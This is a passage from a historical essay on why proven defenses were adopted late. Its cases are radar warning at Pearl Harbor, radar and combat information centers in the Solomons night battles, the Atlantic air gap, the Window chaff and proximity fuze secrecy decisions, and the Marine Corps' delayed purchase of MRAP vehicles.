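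Nobody at the center could identify friendly aircraft, because the navy, the bomber command and the army headquarters had not yet assigned their liaison officers. Tyler did not know that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from the mainland that morning, but he guessed it because he had heard a Honolulu radio station playing on his drive to work, which he took as a sign that bombers were coming in. In the navy secretary's early report, printed in the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*, the officer instead assumed that the aircraft came from the carrier *Enterprise*. The inquiries never needed to settle which guess he had made, because he had no one to ask in either case.

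A naval liaison officer might have known about that morning's submarine report as well as the location of the American carriers. At 7:12 the naval base's watch officer received a report that the destroyer *Ward* had helped sink a small submarine near the harbor, according to the official findings reprinted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. Eight minutes later Tyler heard about the large flight from the north. The two reports would have been much more alarming together, but they had reached different services.

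The third thing missing was authority. Bergquist wanted the controller to direct the army's and navy's anti-aircraft guns and to know the movements of all aircraft, much as Dowding's staff did. He met little interest, which he attributed mainly to senior officers' ignorance of what an air defense could do. The air force also wanted to take over the radar stations and get them running, but the Signal Corps insisted on installing them first, and headquarters agreed. Bergquist thought this dispute caused a delay of about a month. The army's alert plan made things worse. According to an account hosted by ibiblio, the department would activate the warning center after learning that an air attack was coming, so the first warning had to come from somewhere else.

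A better answer from Tyler would probably have reduced the casualties without stopping the raid. The contact came 53 minutes before the attack and the telephone call 35 minutes before, so the defenders had more time than in the British timetable above. But army aircraft in Hawaii were on four hours' notice, and with so little ammunition and so few pilots at hand, only a handful of fighters could have taken off. With an alarm, gunners could still have gone to their weapons and sailors could have closed watertight doors.

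The Army Board's 1944 report criticized Tyler for his "assumption of authority", in a passage quoted in Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*. This seems harsh, because his superiors had left him in charge of a room he barely understood. The rest of the day supports this reading. Crews were back at their posts by about 8:30, but according to the official findings, the system gave no reliable information about the Japanese aircraft returning to their carriers. Tyler believed that plotters had recorded tracks leading north, but he didn't send them to anyone and said he had been too confused to think of it. Everyone knew by then that the aircraft were hostile, but the center still had no practiced way of getting its information to the people who needed it.

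### Night battles in the Solomons

*Adaptation in Ambiguity* (Haley, 2026) reports that the American navy had no operational radar before 1940, so its prewar plans and war games had no rules for using it. The United States Fleet issued guidance on tactics in March 1942, in *Radar Bulletin No. 1* (1942). Five months later American marines landed on Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands, and the Japanese navy began to contest the surrounding waters at night.

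The Japanese ships there had no radar and relied on carefully trained lookouts with large binoculars. At Savo Island, on the night of 8 to 9 August, they destroyed four Allied heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 sailors in about 37 minutes, according to *Disaster at Savo Island, 1942* (Quantock, 2002). A U.S. Naval Institute blog post lists reliance on early radar among the causes of the Allies' confusion. Crowded waters, poor charts and bad visibility also contributed.

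By October all nine ships in Rear Admiral Norman Scott's force carried some kind of radar, although one destroyer's set was out of order. Six had search radar. Four of these had only the SC, which was designed to warn of aircraft, but the light cruisers *Boise* and *Helena* had the newer SG, which was much better at finding ships. On the night of 11 October, off Cape Esperance, Scott kept his flagship's SC switched off. A rumor had spread through the fleet that the Japanese could detect its transmissions. Haley finds no conclusive evidence that they could, and the Japanese were plainly surprised that night.

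Scott had to depend on what other ships told him by voice radio. At 23:26 the cruiser *Salt Lake City* reported three contacts at 16,000 yards. Six minutes later Scott ordered his column to reverse course. The turn went wrong, and three of his destroyers were left hurrying back toward the front along the side where the enemy was approaching. *Boise* and *Helena* then found the Japanese with their SG sets at about 14,000 yards, but Scott could not tell whether the ships they reported were Japanese or his own destroyers.

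At 23:46 *Helena* asked permission to open fire. Scott answered "Roger", meaning only that he had received her last message. *Helena* took it as permission and fired, and the other ships joined in. The Americans sank a heavy cruiser and a destroyer, but some of their shells hit the destroyers *Farenholt* and *Duncan*, and *Duncan* later sank. Scott admitted that the misunderstanding showed a lack of training. His force had handled its radar contacts badly, but he won because they still gave him a few minutes in which the Japanese did not know he was there.

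Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan gave up even that advantage a month later. On the night of 12 to 13 November he led 13 ships to stop a Japanese force coming to bombard the American airfield. His flagship, *San Francisco*, had no SG radar. The destroyer at the head of his column, *Cushing*, had no useful search radar either, and sighted the Japanese by eye at 3,000 yards. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Radio over Radar* describes how *Helena* tried to keep the admiral informed by radio but fell behind events. As the two forces ran into each other, Callaghan's flagship was still asking the destroyer *O'Bannon* for the range.

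At 01:48 Callaghan ordered odd-numbered ships in his column to fire to starboard and even-numbered ones to port, whatever lay on each side. *San Francisco* hit the American cruiser *Atlanta* with about 19 shells, killing Scott, and Japanese fire killed Callaghan soon afterward. More than 1,400 Americans died in the battle and its aftermath, but it achieved its purpose of preventing the bombardment.

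Historians disagree about how much it mattered that the flagship lacked suitable radar. The Naval History and Heritage Command argues that better placement and use of radar would almost certainly have changed the action. Admiral Raymond Spruance wrote three months later that with an SG set Callaghan would have been more certain of his own formation. Callaghan may have had little choice about equipment. Commander Bruce McCandless, who survived the battle aboard *San Francisco*, pointed out that after the earlier losses the navy could not spare ships for the long voyage to a shipyard. But Callaghan could have put a ship with good radar at the head of the column, or moved to one himself.

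Hone (2017), in *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works*, argues more generally that commanders had enough information but could not put it together. Reports reached a captain from radar operators, lookouts and other ships while he was steering and fighting, and he soon fell back on what he could see from the bridge. Cape Esperance supports Hone's argument, because Scott received SG contacts in time but could not interpret them. A better set in *San Francisco* would have spared Callaghan some slow radio conversations, but someone would still have had to tell 13 American echoes from a dozen Japanese ones.

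### A room for the information

One ship in Callaghan's column, the destroyer *Fletcher*, had found a solution. She was last in line, where her good radar was of least use to the admiral. Her executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room and watched the displays. He told the captain and the weapons officers what was happening and directed them toward targets, so the captain no longer had to work out the situation himself.

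In the same month Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered all his ships to establish a combat information center. A team there would plot and evaluate reports from radar, lookouts and radio, then give the captain a short summary. The center did for one ship roughly what the filter room did for Britain. Nimitz's bulletin explained the center's purpose but not how to arrange it, so each ship tried its own method. Heinz (2025), in *SG Radar in the Solomon Islands Campaign*, likewise traces the center to disappointment with radar in the first night battles.

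Hone regards the vague order as a strength, because many ships could experiment at once and share what worked. He is probably right that this was faster, since no one at Pearl Harbor knew the best layout in November 1942. But the navy's habit of letting each admiral develop his own tactics had also hurt Callaghan, whose ships came together at short notice with no common method. Rear Admiral Carleton Wright took over another force just before the battle of Tassafaronga at the end of November. He hesitated at the critical moment, and Japanese torpedoes crippled his cruisers. In June 1943 Nimitz's headquarters responded to the lack of a common method by issuing a standard manual of tactics, so that ships could join a new force without long instructions.

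The centers spread through new ships, refits and training. Nimitz's destroyer commander brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to develop the method, and by late 1943 Wylie was running a school for captains and crews in the combat zone. The carriers *Essex* and *Independence*, commissioned in December 1942 and January 1943, were the lead ships of large classes built with spacious centers, according to ETHW's *The Gilbert and Marshall Islands*, a chapter of an online history of naval fighter direction. Designers put the rooms below decks, partly to keep out curious visitors. Older ships got theirs during overhauls.

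In November 1943, Rear Admiral Stanton Merrill used information centers to coordinate separate groups of ships and defeat the Japanese at Empress Augusta Bay. Captain Arleigh Burke sank three destroyers off Cape St. George on 25 November and reported that "at no time was there confusion or lack of knowledge". The centers do not deserve all the credit, because by then American crews had a year of practice and the Japanese had lost many good ships. But confusion had ruined earlier battles, and Burke specifically praised the centers for preventing it. ibiblio's *The Combat Information Center*, a later navy doctrine manual, includes sections on organization and training and an appendix of radar drills.

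The navy had already learned some of this from directing fighters. A school on Oahu was training officers to guide aircraft by radar, and four of them reached Guadalcanal on 8 October 1942, according to ETHW's *Fighter Direction Spreads from the Carriers*. By November they had a dugout with telephone lines to two radar sites and three anti-aircraft batteries. But on 11 October, three days after they arrived, Scott's cruisers were sending him radar contacts with nobody assigned to sort them. Different specialists handled gunnery and air defense, which may be why the method did not spread faster from air defense to gunnery.

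### Other countries with radar

France, Germany and Japan also researched radar, but none had a system like Dowding's in 1940. In France, the engineer Pierre David experimented with radio detection between the wars. According to *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023), the French pursued several lines of development without choosing one and never connected their experiments to a plan for air defense. The obstacle was not a lack of money or interest. Some of the researchers left for private industry.

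Germany had good air-warning radar when the war began. But its air force was built mainly to support offensives, and no German commander controlled every part of home defense as Dowding did in Britain. Wood contrasts Dowding's single command with the Luftwaffe's several, each with different kinds of aircraft and different tasks. Germany built a radar-controlled night defense once British bombers were regularly attacking its cities, so it probably lacked one earlier more because of its priorities than its technical ability.

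Japan had an air-warning radar station on Guadalcanal when the Americans landed, but its navy was slow to install radar on ships. American intelligence first got firm evidence of Japanese shipborne radar from a November 1943 photograph showing an antenna on the cruiser *Haguro*. Japan's excellent lookouts may have made radar seem less urgent. The Japanese had won at Savo Island using lookouts with binoculars, so officers who saw that battle had little reason to ask for unfamiliar equipment.

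### How long each stage took

The first practical problem in dating these cases is that sets and procedures arrived separately. The table gives both for the American navy.

| Stage | British air defense by day | US Navy in night surface battles |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | February 1935 | By 1940 |
| Leaders accept it | Autumn 1935 | By 1940, for the sets |
| Leaders order it | About the end of 1935 | Sets from 1940; information centers in November 1942 |
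| General use | August 1939 | Sets by October 1942; information centers during 1943 |
| Competent use | July 1940 | November 1943 |

In Britain, nearly four years passed between the order for radar and its general use, and another 11 months passed before the system was ready for a major attack. Construction took longest, but almost all of it happened in peacetime, and the air force used those years to develop procedures as well as build towers. When Britain went to war in September 1939, it only had to learn to use the system well.

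The American navy also spent longest on the last stage once it was at war. Cape Esperance, where every ship had radar, came ten months after Pearl Harbor, and the victories of November 1943 came 13 months after that. More equipment would have helped a little, but practice would have helped more, as Scott's experience suggests. He had drilled his ships intensively for two weeks before Cape Esperance, and they survived a botched turn and a misunderstood order. Callaghan had no time to drill. But the exercises that Haley lists for Scott's force covered searchlights, gunnery and defense against destroyers, not passing radar contacts from one ship to another.

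## Defenses held back by allocation and secrecy: patrol aircraft, chaff and proximity fuzes

By 1942 few Allied officers doubted that aircraft could protect a convoy or that a cloud of metal strips could confuse radar, but both defenses still came late. Commanders had assigned the most suitable patrol aircraft to other missions, and Britain kept the strips secret for fear that Germany would copy them.

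### The mid-Atlantic air gap

Aircraft from Britain, Iceland and Newfoundland could not reach the middle of the North Atlantic. *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"* (Goette, 2005) puts the uncovered area at about 300 miles from east to west and 600 from north to south. RAF Coastal Command, which protected shipping, had flying boats that could work up to 440 or 600 miles from base and twin-engined aircraft that could work only 250 to 340 miles out.

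The Liberator, an American four-engined bomber, could cover the gap after a conversion. Mechanics removed about 2,000 pounds of equipment, including the upper gun turret, and fitted two 335-gallon fuel tanks in the bomb bay. This raised its total range from about 1,700 miles to about 2,400. This very-long-range version could fly sorties of up to 14 hours, meeting a convoy 700 to 1,000 miles out and spending at least a third of its flying time nearby.

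A patrol aircraft could protect a convoy by forcing a submarine to dive, even if it did not sink it, because a submerged boat could not keep up. At the average speeds given in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Airpower vs U-boats*, a submarine that spent two hours underwater at 3 knots fell 14 nautical miles behind a 10-knot merchant ship and needed nearly three hours on the surface to catch up. In The War Illustrated's *I Was There We Got the Convoy Through the U-Boats* (1943), Squadron Leader Bulloch, a Liberator pilot, described finding a submarine on the surface about 11 miles behind the convoy, hurrying to catch up. It dived as he attacked.

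In early September 1942, a single Liberator made eight submarines dive around one convoy, which lost no ships while the aircraft was there. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, wrote in his war diary that he was "gravely concerned" that he would soon face such patrols over almost the whole North Atlantic. But only one squadron flew very-long-range Liberators, and for most of 1942 it had eight or nine fit for operations. At the end of October, the 44 ships of convoy SC 107 left the protection of aircraft from Newfoundland, and submarines sank 15 of the ships. Liberators reached the convoy on 5 November and attacked two submarines, and Dönitz called off the battle.

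### Bombing Germany or covering convoys

In February 1942 A. V. Alexander, the minister in charge of the navy, asked for nine squadrons of American heavy bombers to be moved from Bomber Command to Coastal Command. The Air Staff refused because bombing was Britain's only direct way of striking Germany and offered some help to the Soviet Union. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, added that targets at sea were "uncertain, fleeting and difficult to hit". Sir Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, warned that the Americans might cut Britain's supply of heavy bombers if the RAF used them over the ocean.

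Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that his bombers could attack German naval power at its source. He compared hunting submarines at sea to cutting tiny blood vessels one at a time instead of cutting the artery. But according to NZETC's *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, British and American observers had profound doubts about bombing the submarine bases in France, where concrete roofs were sometimes more than 12 feet thick.

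The Admiralty and Coastal Command answered that Britain would lose the war if it lost the war at sea. Bombers also needed fuel that came by ship. On 4 November 1942 Sir Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, told a new cabinet committee on submarine warfare that forty very-long-range Liberators could close the gap. American factories built more than 19,000 Liberators in total.

Churchill had long supported the bombers. As late as 24 October he wrote that the bombing offensive should come first in Britain's air effort. Then he saw the shipping losses for October, 94 ships totaling 619,000 tons, and changed his mind within two weeks. On 18 November his committee put the protection of shipping ahead of bombing.

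Goette blames the delay mainly on the preference for bombing, and on Churchill in particular. Bell (2024), in *The Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap," and the Delay*, argues that this can't be the main explanation, because in late 1942 Coastal Command already had most of the Liberators that closed the gap and was using them to hunt submarines crossing the Bay of Biscay. On 1 September Canadian officers visiting the Admiralty discussed extending the range of these aircraft, as Canada had done with its flying boats, but the British showed no interest until November. Joubert had rejected the idea when it was first raised, because he expected small aircraft carriers to cover the gap and thought hunting submarines was worth more than escorting ships.

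Hillsdale College adds that the navy did not ask for very-long-range Liberators in 1942, because none were available. According to the Naval Submarine League, Bomber Command had rejected Liberators for night operations over Germany because German fighters would have seen their exhaust flames, so Harris was not competing for them for that purpose.

Bell is more convincing about the autumn of 1942. If Coastal Command had received more Liberators that summer, Joubert would probably have sent them to Biscay too. The preference for bombing mattered more earlier in the year, when it left the one suitable squadron short of replacements.

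The two commands also competed for a new radar with a wavelength of 10 centimeters. Coastal Command wanted it to find surfaced submarines, and Bomber Command wanted it to find cities in darkness and cloud. The Admiralty feared that the Germans would recover a set from a bomber shot down over land, whereas one lost in the Atlantic would sink. Bomber Command won priority and gave the sets to its Pathfinders, the squadrons that marked targets for the rest. Soon afterward the Germans found one in a wrecked bomber and began working on countermeasures. Converted Liberators still got the radar in time for the battles of spring 1943.

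### From the order to the ocean

On 12 November 1942 the cabinet committee decided to convert the 33 Liberators on the Biscay patrols. Seventeen were due by the end of January, but only two were in service by 5 February, after conversions that took 53 and 25 days. The workshop in Scotland had too many other jobs, and mechanics had to remove and reinstall badly built tail turrets. At the end of March Coastal Command had 34 very-long-range Liberators, of which 20 were fit to fly.

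The western side of the gap stayed open longer. Canadian officers had asked for Liberators in July 1941, before the problem was urgent, and Canada had crews with experience in Newfoundland. British officers doubted the Canadians' efficiency and wanted to keep control of such scarce aircraft. Admiral King had sent the US Navy's Liberators to the Pacific. General Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, feared that giving any to Canada would encourage further diversions from the bombing of Germany. His service told the Canadians to ask the navy, while the navy looked to the army to supply the aircraft.

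President Roosevelt had to intervene in March to get American squadrons moving. On 24 March Britain agreed to give Canada 15 Liberators, and the first flew an operational sortie on 10 May. In April the RAF already had about 45 very-long-range aircraft, more than Joubert's forty, but on the 20th an Admiralty official still described a large gap because too few were in Newfoundland.

After the Canadian visit of 1 September, the British took about ten weeks to order the conversions and another 26 weeks to get continuous cover across the ocean. In the first twenty days of March, submarines sank 97 ships totaling more than half a million tons. In the mid-Atlantic battles of May, the Allies sank 41 submarines, compared with 87 in all of 1942. Dönitz moved his boats elsewhere from 17 May, and merchant losses had fallen sharply by the end of the month. Buckley, a historian of Coastal Command, writes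 that closing the gap effectively won the Atlantic campaign. Bell considers the aircraft essential but also credits more escorts, better training and codebreaking. Escort carriers had also joined the convoys in March.

### What one Liberator was worth

Blackett, who was also making the case for larger convoys, worked out in February 1943 how many ships one Liberator could save. MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, retraces the arithmetic:

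| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ships lost per day without air cover | 75 ships in 43 days | 1.74 |
| Ships lost per day with air cover | 24 ships in 38 days | 0.63 |
| Ships saved per day of cover | 1.74 − 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Liberator sorties per day of cover | 147 sorties in 38 days | 3.9 |
| Sorties needed to save one ship | 3.9 ÷ 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Ships saved over an aircraft's life of 45 sorties | 45 ÷ 3.5 | 13 |
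| Submarines sunk over the same life | 45 × 43 attacks ÷ 147 sorties × 8% | 1 |
| Ships saved by sinking that submarine | Blackett's rule of thumb | 3 |

The total is 16 ships. At October's average size, they would come to about 105,000 tons.

MacKay is confident that the same aircraft would have achieved much less as a bomber, though Blackett's paper did not calculate this. A bomber over Germany lasted only about 20 sorties. According to Goette, a British survey after the war estimated that all the bombing of 1942 had reduced German war production by 0.5 percent, and one aircraft's share of that would be minute. Bombing became more destructive in 1943, but it would have had to improve enormously to change this conclusion.

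The estimate of 13 ships saved per aircraft is uncertain because days with air cover may also have differed from other days in weather, distance from land or the number of submarines nearby. But even if aircraft caused only a third of the difference, each one saved about four ships, not counting the effect of any submarines it sank. Each additional aircraft would have saved fewer ships as the gap filled, so the estimate is a much better guide to the value of the first few dozen Liberators than to that of the thousandth.

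Harris replied, without giving a calculation, that the extra successes would be negligible with so many submarines at sea. Critics dismissed Blackett's paper as "slide rule strategy", but Portal came to accept its reasoning, and in March he decided to convert all ninety new Liberators due to reach the RAF.

The delay was a mistake, and the ten weeks before the order are the hardest to defend. Converting the Biscay aircraft would not have reduced the bombing of Germany. By Blackett's figures, every hundred extra sorties over threatened convoys would have saved about 29 ships, or 190,000 tons. This fits Bell's judgment that the delay probably led to the loss of hundreds of thousands of tons of shipping.

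### Window and Düppel

Window was the British code name for bundles of metallized strips, now called chaff, that bombers dropped to confuse radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects the signal strongly, so a falling cloud of strips can look like a formation of aircraft.

The RAF held Window back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. In a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, Harris recalled that he had repeatedly urged its use for many months. The Air Ministry feared that German bombers would drop the same strips over Britain, where night defense also depended on radar. Germany had already developed its own version, Düppel, and held it back for the same reason.

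British bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The planned force was 792 aircraft, according to HistoryNet. The table combines a loss rate for the preceding months from Weapons and Warfare, a figure for the Hamburg raids from a thread collected on Togetter (2023), and totals for later operations.

| Period | Operations | Bombers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April–25 July 1943 | Major raids on Germany | 4.9% |
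| 24 July–3 August 1943 | Four raids on Hamburg | Under 3% |
| 23 August–4 September 1943 | Three raids on Berlin | 7.5% (125 of 1,669) |
| Winter of 1943–44 | All night operations | 3.8% (1,117 of 29,449) |

If the four Hamburg raids were all about as large as the first, Window saved at least 60 bombers in ten days. The crews it protected burned the city, and between 37,000 and 42,000 people died there.

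The advantage faded quickly. German fighter pilots adopted a method called Wild Boar, searching for bombers above the target by eye, and helped bring down 58 on the first Berlin raid a month later. Around the turn of the year, Germany introduced SN-2, an airborne radar that Window barely affected. Berlin was a longer flight into stronger defenses, so the rise to 7.5 percent does not show that Window had become useless. The winter figure is also a poor comparison with the spring because it includes easier operations.

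### The ban on proximity fuzes over land

An ordinary anti-aircraft shell had to hit an aircraft directly or explode at a time the gunners had set in advance. A proximity fuze contained a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and set off the shell when the echo from a nearby target became strong enough. American work on the fuze began in 1940. In one trial, the cruiser *Cleveland* used it to destroy three target drones. The cruiser *Helena* used it to shoot down a Japanese dive bomber on 5 January 1943, according to NavWeaps.

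General Arnold worried that the enemy would recover a fuze and use it against Allied aircraft. According to Allen, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American high command, banned its use anywhere the enemy might find a dud. Ships could fire it at sea, where duds sank. *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge* (Ross, 2013) dates the fuze's first use in the European theater to 12 June 1944, against German flying bombs aimed at England.

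Most of the British heavy guns facing the flying bombs stood along the coast, so their duds also fell into the sea. A forum post, *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?*, reports that the share of flying bombs destroyed in the coastal gun belt rose from 17 to 74 percent. Better radar and aiming equipment contributed to the improvement.

Field artillery in Europe was at first barred from using proximity fuzes because the Germans could recover the duds. The fuzes made shells burst above the ground, where they are much more dangerous to soldiers in trenches. The ban ended in December 1944, according to Library of War's *The Proximity Fuze*, and General Patton's guns fired the new shells near Echternach on the night of 25 December.

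The fear that Germany would copy the proximity fuze was reasonable. Flight Journal quotes General Earle Partridge, who commanded an American bomber division, as saying that German flak guns with proximity fuzes "would have given our formation a drubbing". According to a February 1945 intelligence estimate, Germany would need at least six months to produce the fuze if it captured one.

### When withholding pays

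Withholding a device makes sense if the losses it would prevent now are smaller than the losses expected later from the enemy's copy. Those expected losses equal the chance that using the device leads to a copy, times the monthly losses it would cause, times the number of months the enemy could use the copy before the war ends.

Suppose a device would save 400 lives a month, but six months after its first use, an enemy copy would begin to kill 2,000 people a month. These figures are invented, except for the six-month copying time, which comes from the intelligence estimate. The table shows the result of first using the device at different points in the last fifteen months of a war.

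| Months of war left at first use | Lives saved | Expected cost if the chance of copying is 50% | Net lives saved | Expected cost if the chance is 10% | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

If the chance of copying is 50 percent, the best policy is to wait until six months remain, when a copy would come too late to matter, and then use the device. If the chance is 10 percent, it is better to use the device at once, because every month of waiting means more lives lost. The two policies are equally good at 20 percent, where an extra month of use saves 400 lives but also leads to an expected loss of 400.

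If Germany needed six months to copy the fuze, one recovered after early November 1944 could not have hurt the Allies in Europe, where the war ended on 8 May 1945. In hindsight, then, they lifted the ban about a month late. They didn't know when the war would end, but in September many of their commanders expected to win by Christmas and therefore had little reason to fear a German copy. Japan was a better reason for caution, because that war seemed likely to last longer and Germany might have shared the design. On the whole the ban was sensible, because the navy and coastal guns could still use the fuze where it was safe, and field artillery lost at most a few months.

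Whether Britain was right to delay using Window, its chaff, depends partly on how long the effect would have lasted. Suppose Window had permanently cut the loss rate by one percentage point, and Bomber Command had flown 3,000 sorties a month during the year of delay. Using it would have saved 360 bombers with about 2,500 men aboard. If there was a 50 percent chance that this would prompt Germany to use chaff too, waiting was right only if German use would have caused more than 5,000 extra deaths in Britain. Early in 1942 it was reasonable to fear that many deaths, because the Blitz of 1940 and 1941 had killed over 40,000 people. The fear was much harder to justify by the spring of 1943, when most German bombers were in Russia and the Mediterranean.

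If Window's advantage would have lasted only about a month, early use looks less attractive. Over 3,000 sorties, a loss rate two percentage points lower would have saved 60 bombers, but the RAF would have used up the surprise while its bomber force was still small. Waiting through 1942 was therefore defensible on either assumption, but the Air Ministry probably waited a few months too long in 1943. Germany's decision was easier to defend, because by then it had far more to lose from strips dropped over its cities than to gain from dropping them over Britain, though that reason no longer applied after Hamburg.

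These calculations leave out the possibility that an enemy who recovers a device may learn to defeat it. According to WW2DB, an American researcher named Salisbury built a radio jammer in only two weeks that set off proximity fuzes about 4,000 feet from the target instead of 40. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, kept the jammer even more secret than the fuze because he believed the armed forces would never use the fuze if they knew about the jammer. Officers who didn't know could weigh the risk that Germany would copy a captured fuze, but they had no reason to suspect how easily Germany might learn to jam one.

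## Slow procurement under fire: mine-resistant vehicles and drone defense

Rhodesia developed mine-resistant vehicles during its bush war, and South Africa began work on its own in the early 1970s. Nobody had any reason to keep the technology secret, and by 2003 manufacturers offered third- and fourth-generation designs. Yet American forces entered Iraq with very few of the vehicles. When Marines there asked for 1,169 in February 2005, the Pentagon took more than two years to make the purchase a priority.

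### What the armed forces knew before Iraq

A mine or roadside bomb harms people in a vehicle through flying fragments, blast pressure and sudden acceleration. The Humvee, the standard light vehicle of the American forces, had an aluminum body and a flat floor close to the ground, which took the full force of an explosion underneath. Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are heavy trucks with a V-shaped hull that deflects much of the blast to the sides.

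The Pentagon had decades of evidence that its vehicles were vulnerable to mines, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), an audit of how the Marine Corps handled the request. Mines caused 23 percent of American vehicle losses in the Second World War, 56 percent in Korea, 70 percent in Vietnam and about 60 percent in both the 1991 Gulf War and Somalia. Other countries' mine-resistant vehicles had cut injuries from mines by 60 to 70 percent and almost eliminated deaths.

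In June 1994 an Army report on Somalia called the Humvee a "death trap" if an antitank mine exploded under it, even with an added armor kit. The kit protected against less than 12 pounds of explosive, but ordinary antitank mines in Somalia contained 12 to 16 pounds, and remote-controlled ones contained 30 to 60. The report recommended mine-resistant vehicles for all travel outside secured routes. It circulated throughout the Army and the Marine Corps, but neither service set a formal requirement for such vehicles. In May 2001 the Army staff stopped an effort to buy a small number for emergencies. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the Army warned its commanders to expect remote-controlled roadside bombs.

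### Where the request stalled

A Marine commander in the field could request equipment by sending an urgent need statement to the Marine Corps Combat Development Command. A working group there had to propose a course of action to a requirements council chaired by the Assistant Commandant, the second most senior Marine. If the council approved, another office, Systems Command, could buy the equipment.

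The Marine Corps already knew how to buy mine-resistant vehicles, because it had obtained a few for specialists. In December 2003, Marines in Iraq asked for 27 for their engineers, and they had them by October 2004. In April 2005, a Pentagon task force released $92 million for 122 bomb-disposal vehicles of the same type, and the first reached the field in August.

General Dennis Hejlik signed the request for 1,169 vehicles on 17 February 2005. He wanted 759 combat vehicles, 229 troop carriers, 65 vehicles for engineers and bomb disposal, 58 cargo trucks and 58 ambulances. Systems Command had seen a draft in November and had already found nine possible suppliers.

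The working group discussed the cost, the reliability of the few vehicles already in Iraq, and whether such heavy trucks suited a force that has to move quickly by sea. It also asked whether a "100-percent solution" existed. By the end of March it had written a paper on the options. The latest surviving version recommended buying a limited number immediately, but nobody could later tell the auditors which version had gone to the general in charge. On 29 March a group of mid-level officers briefed a safety board of senior generals and proposed MRAPs on a large scale. The Assistant Commandant favored the idea and ordered a study of a mine-resistant replacement for the Humvee, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone carried it out.

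In June General Michael Hagee, the Commandant, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with the M1114, a factory-armored version. The plan required 1,809 vehicles and would cost about $415 million. A senior logistics general told his colleagues that the M1114 was the best protection available. The commander of Marine forces in the Pacific, whose headquarters had forwarded Hejlik's request, answered that the Corps needed more than armored Humvees, but he never learned what became of his advice.

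On 8 August 2005 the working group told the council that Systems Command was developing a solution. But Systems Command was waiting for the council to approve a requirement, which the working group never submitted. Each office could believe that another office was responsible for the next step. The request stayed in a tracking system until 7 November 2006, when an information technology specialist closed it.

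Hagee told the auditors that he had never meant the Humvee decision to stop work on MRAPs. Hejlik said the M1114 had met the threat of early 2005 and he had expected the new vehicles in two to five years. But the inspector general pointed out, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that Hejlik's request gave the vehicles first priority and described the need as immediate.

The Humvee decision was reasonable because the factory was already producing M1114s and most attacks in 2005 hit vehicles from the side. In the summer of 2006, insurgents began placing more bombs underneath vehicles, partly because armor had made side attacks less effective. Hejlik explained that he had expected the enemy to adapt, which was a good reason to order MRAPs while the Humvees were arriving. MRAPs ordered in 2005 could have been reaching Iraq by summer 2006.

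The armored Humvee is the only rival purchase that the auditors identify. According to the audit, it was easier to buy than the mine-resistant trucks and had satisfied most of the generals. The working group never brought the truck request to a decision, although Marine Corps rules required it to propose a course of action to the council. Critics suspect a wider hostility to the trucks, and a strongly partisan article in Small Wars Journal blames a "not invented here" mentality at the Pentagon. In September 2007 naval auditors concluded that the Marine Corps's urgent-needs process "was not effective", according to POGO's *Government Audit*, and the Corps later required every urgent request to go to the council.

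### From a second request to mass production

The Marines eventually got the vehicles through a different channel. In May 2006 the Marine command in western Iraq asked the Joint Staff, which serves all the armed services, for 185 MRAPs, and in July it asked for another 1,000. These requests led to a joint program for 1,185 vehicles, only 16 more than Hejlik had wanted. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, made MRAPs the Pentagon's top acquisition priority on 2 May 2007 and ordered the creation of a task force at the end of the month.

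Production then grew quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, judged the results "very good overall", according to DefenceTalk's *Defense Acquisitions Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*. Officials ordered vehicles during testing and used the test results to improve later orders. The program's high priority encouraged contractors to buy steel with their own money before orders arrived. The government installed the radios and other equipment itself.

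| Stage | Date | Months since Hejlik's request |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | June 1994, after Somalia | – |
| Leaders accept it | Second half of 2006, when the joint program began | 17 to 22 |
| Leaders order MRAPs in bulk | May 2007 | 26 |
| General use | May 2008 (9,121 delivered) to November 2008 (12,073 shipped) | 39 to 45 |

Competent use of the vehicles has no clear date, because units received them at different times. In the table, 26 months passed between the request and the bulk order, compared with 12 to 18 months between the bulk order and general use. Gates couldn't have obtained 9,000 vehicles in a year if the technology had been immature. Manufacturers would probably have filled a 2005 order more slowly, because they were still small, but the order would also have made them expand sooner.

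### How many lives the vehicles saved

Mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs) clearly protected people when a bomb exploded. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that a Marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than one in an armored Humvee. Breaking Defense (2012) reports that Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, said troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. He presumably meant 14 times less likely to die, because survival could rise fourteenfold only if nearly everyone in a bombed Humvee had been dying.

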